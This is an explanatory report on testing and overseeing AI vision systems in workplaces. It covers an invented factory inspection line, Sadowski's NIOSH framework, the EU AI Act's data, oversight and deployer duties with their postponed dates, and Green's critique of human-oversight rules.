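Every software update needs a new test, because an update can improve average performance while introducing new errors. Suppose an update fixes 7 of the 10 misses on a set of 100 known defects but causes 5 new ones. The miss rate falls from 10% to 8%, but five of the eight misses are now unfamiliar to the inspectors. The factory should run the old and new versions on the same images, examine every result that changed, and tell inspectors what to look for. It should also require the supplier to announce updates in advance, and keep some test images secret so that the supplier can't tune the software to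 them.

Managers should decide before each test what result would make them suspend the system or return to full inspection. Otherwise they may explain away a bad result by changing what counts as an error, as people did in the food plants that Joyce and Nabrzyski studied.

### What employers and developers can each control

Sadowski offers a framework that workplace safety staff can use to examine trained systems. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) funded the work but has not adopted it as its official position. Sadowski based the framework on an informal literature review and conversations with specialists, and presents it as a starting point for research. The framework helps employers decide what to ask, but does not show which measures work.

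In this framework, software cannot physically injure anyone by itself, but it changes the risks from the equipment it controls. A forklift can hit someone whether a driver or a trained system steers it. Safety staff can therefore begin with familiar evidence, such as incident reports and compensation claims, even if they know little about AI. They can learn more by asking how the system was trained. In one of Sadowski's examples, a ventilation system trained in dry California malfunctions in humid Florida.

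Sadowski defines over-trust as failing to stop a system's harmful action or recommendation, and under-trust as ignoring or overriding a correct one.

The framework separates measures that the employer can take from those that only the software's developer can take. For a self-driving forklift, the employer can train everyone who works nearby and explain how the company will use the camera footage. The developer has to make the software give understandable explanations, and train and test it on suitable data. As the buyer, the employer can influence that work by asking for data that match the site.

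Applied to the invented line, the division looks like this:

| Problem | What the factory can do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| System misses defects on glossy parts | Inspect those parts by hand and supply images of them | Retrain the system and report results for glossy parts separately |
| Inspectors dismiss correct marks | Give them more time and practice | Reduce false alarms and make marks easier to check |
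| Nobody knows how many defects the system clears | Open a random sample of cleared parts | Save the image and score of every cleared part |

Sadowski also reminds employers that they may not need a trained system. A laser curtain or a door with a switch may be safer than a camera for shutting off hazardous machinery when someone enters a restricted area. Those devices can fail too, but a door switch doesn't depend on whether the training images included people dressed like the person entering.

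### The European Union's rules

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern systems it classes as high-risk. Some duties apply to the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and others to the deployer, which uses it at work. Three articles deal most directly with imperfect training data and human checks.

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. A supplier that trained a high-risk system only on matte parts would struggle to meet this standard if it sold the system for glossy ones.

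The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to design systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The systems must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. But awareness may not be enough, just as feeling responsible was not enough for the students in the circuit-board experiment.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties. An employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell affected workers before using it. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use.

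None of the three articles sets a maximum miss rate or explicitly requires an employer to recheck cleared items. A company could appoint a trained overseer and keep every log without learning how many targets its system misses.

#### Which vision systems the rules cover

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III.

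| Workplace system | Position under the amended Act |
|---|---|
| Camera that checks finished goods only for appearance | Not a safety component |
| Camera that stops a machine when a hand comes too close | High-risk if the machine needs outside assessment, but machinery law will set the detailed requirements |
| Medical software that looks for cancer in scans | High-risk if the device needs outside assessment |
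| Software that identifies an unknown person from a distance by their face | High-risk |
| Camera that confirms a worker is the holder of a pass | Not high-risk biometric identification |
| Software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance | High-risk |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, excludes systems used solely for quality control unrelated to safety, but not those whose failure would endanger people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count false negatives, or misses, as a possible failure.

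The draft rules may still leave out some important factory inspections. They describe a safety component as something that is, or is intended to be, part of a regulated product. A camera on a production line isn't part of the brake disc it inspects, so the rules might not cover it, even though a missed crack could kill someone.

The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to machinery law by August 2028. The provisions it must carry over include those on data and human oversight, but not Article 26, which contains the employer's duties.

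Whether a system that watches workers is high-risk depends partly on its purpose. The European Commission's *Employment* gives the example of a courier company whose software looks for mistakes in labels and routes and alerts only the employee in charge. The software falls outside the high-risk category because it supports the work and does not evaluate the workers. A system that inspects parts would probably fall outside it for the same reason, but AI software that used the inspection records to rank inspectors could be high-risk.

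Comparing performance across groups may require sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity. The Omnibus lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data would not suffice. They must protect the data and delete them afterwards. It does not oblige employers to make the comparison.

#### The two-person check

For high-risk remote biometric identification, the Act forbids a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. One of the two may be the system's operator, according to a passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A simple check that someone is who they claim to be does not count as remote identification, according to Statewatch's *Annex I*.

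The second person adds little protection if both people only compare the same two photographs. The photo line-up in Robert Dillon's case was a poor test for the same reason.

The rule also has an exception for police, border control, migration and asylum if EU or national law considers two checks disproportionate. Even then, Article 26 prohibits police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a match from a later search of recorded images. If a similar rule had applied in Dillon's case, police could have pointed to the line-up as additional evidence.

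#### Postponed dates

Articles 10, 14 and 26 do not yet apply. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The EU said it did this because technical standards and national authorities were late.

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage companies from making improvements that would bring an older system under the rules. It applies to each type and model, so a factory could still buy a new unit of an exempt system after the deadline.

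Employers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, even when the system is not high-risk. These measures must take account of the staff's training and the setting. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so employers no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

### The position in the United States

US employers have had less specific direction. Sadowski wrote in mid-2025 that there was no official guidance on workplace AI safety. *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace* (Sadowski and Howard, 2025), published by NIOSH, summarises voluntary options such as independent audits, certification, and joint evaluations by developers and safety staff.

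Certification can't replace testing a system in the workplace where it is used. Howard and Schulte caution in *Exploring Approaches to Keep an AI-Enabled Workplace Safe for Workers* that a design risk may remain hidden until an employer installs the system, and that its source may then be hard to trace. They also found very little detailed guidance on evaluating workplace AI.

### The case against relying on oversight rules

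Rules that require human oversight rely on people to catch a system's errors. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they rarely cited evidence that people can do this. One was a Washington State law that lets agencies use face recognition for certain high-impact decisions if there is "meaningful human review". Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require.

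According to Green, these rules can do harm by making a poor system seem acceptable. An agency that could not justify letting software decide alone can adopt it by adding a reviewer. If the software then makes a mistake, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer.

The same could happen on the invented line. Suppose the system misses 25 defects a shift, and the factory responds by making one inspector approve every part the system clears. In an eight-hour shift, the inspector has about three seconds for each part. If the inspector catches 10% of the misses, 22 or 23 defective parts still leave the factory with a person's approval. The inspector is easy to blame, although the supplier trained the system and the managers set the workload.

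Defenders of human oversight reply that it was meant to work alongside other safeguards. The IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports specialists' view that oversight cannot solve every problem and depends on the overseer's training and authority. The AI Act also sets rules on data, so a provider of a high-risk system would still have to use suitable images even if it added a reviewer. This answers part of Green's objection, but it does not show that a trained overseer will notice the remaining errors.

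People do catch some errors. In Baltimore County, reviewers rejected the false gun alert within two minutes, and ScreenTrustCAD's radiologists dismissed most of the examinations that only the software had flagged. But in both cases the software had flagged something for people to examine. Misses give reviewers no such prompt, so Green's conclusion fits the evidence on vision systems better for misses than for false alarms.

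Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify in writing any use of an algorithm and to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. An agency could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. A private factory has no equivalent public process, but it could ask its safety staff and workers' representatives to review the results of a local trial.

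A strict demand for proof could also keep out systems that would improve on current practice. On the invented line, fewer defects escape when inspectors properly examine only the marked parts than when they work without the system. The factory could justify that arrangement by its results, without claiming that anyone oversees the cleared parts. It should then record that managers chose to leave those parts unchecked, so that nobody later blames inspectors for defects they had no chance to see.
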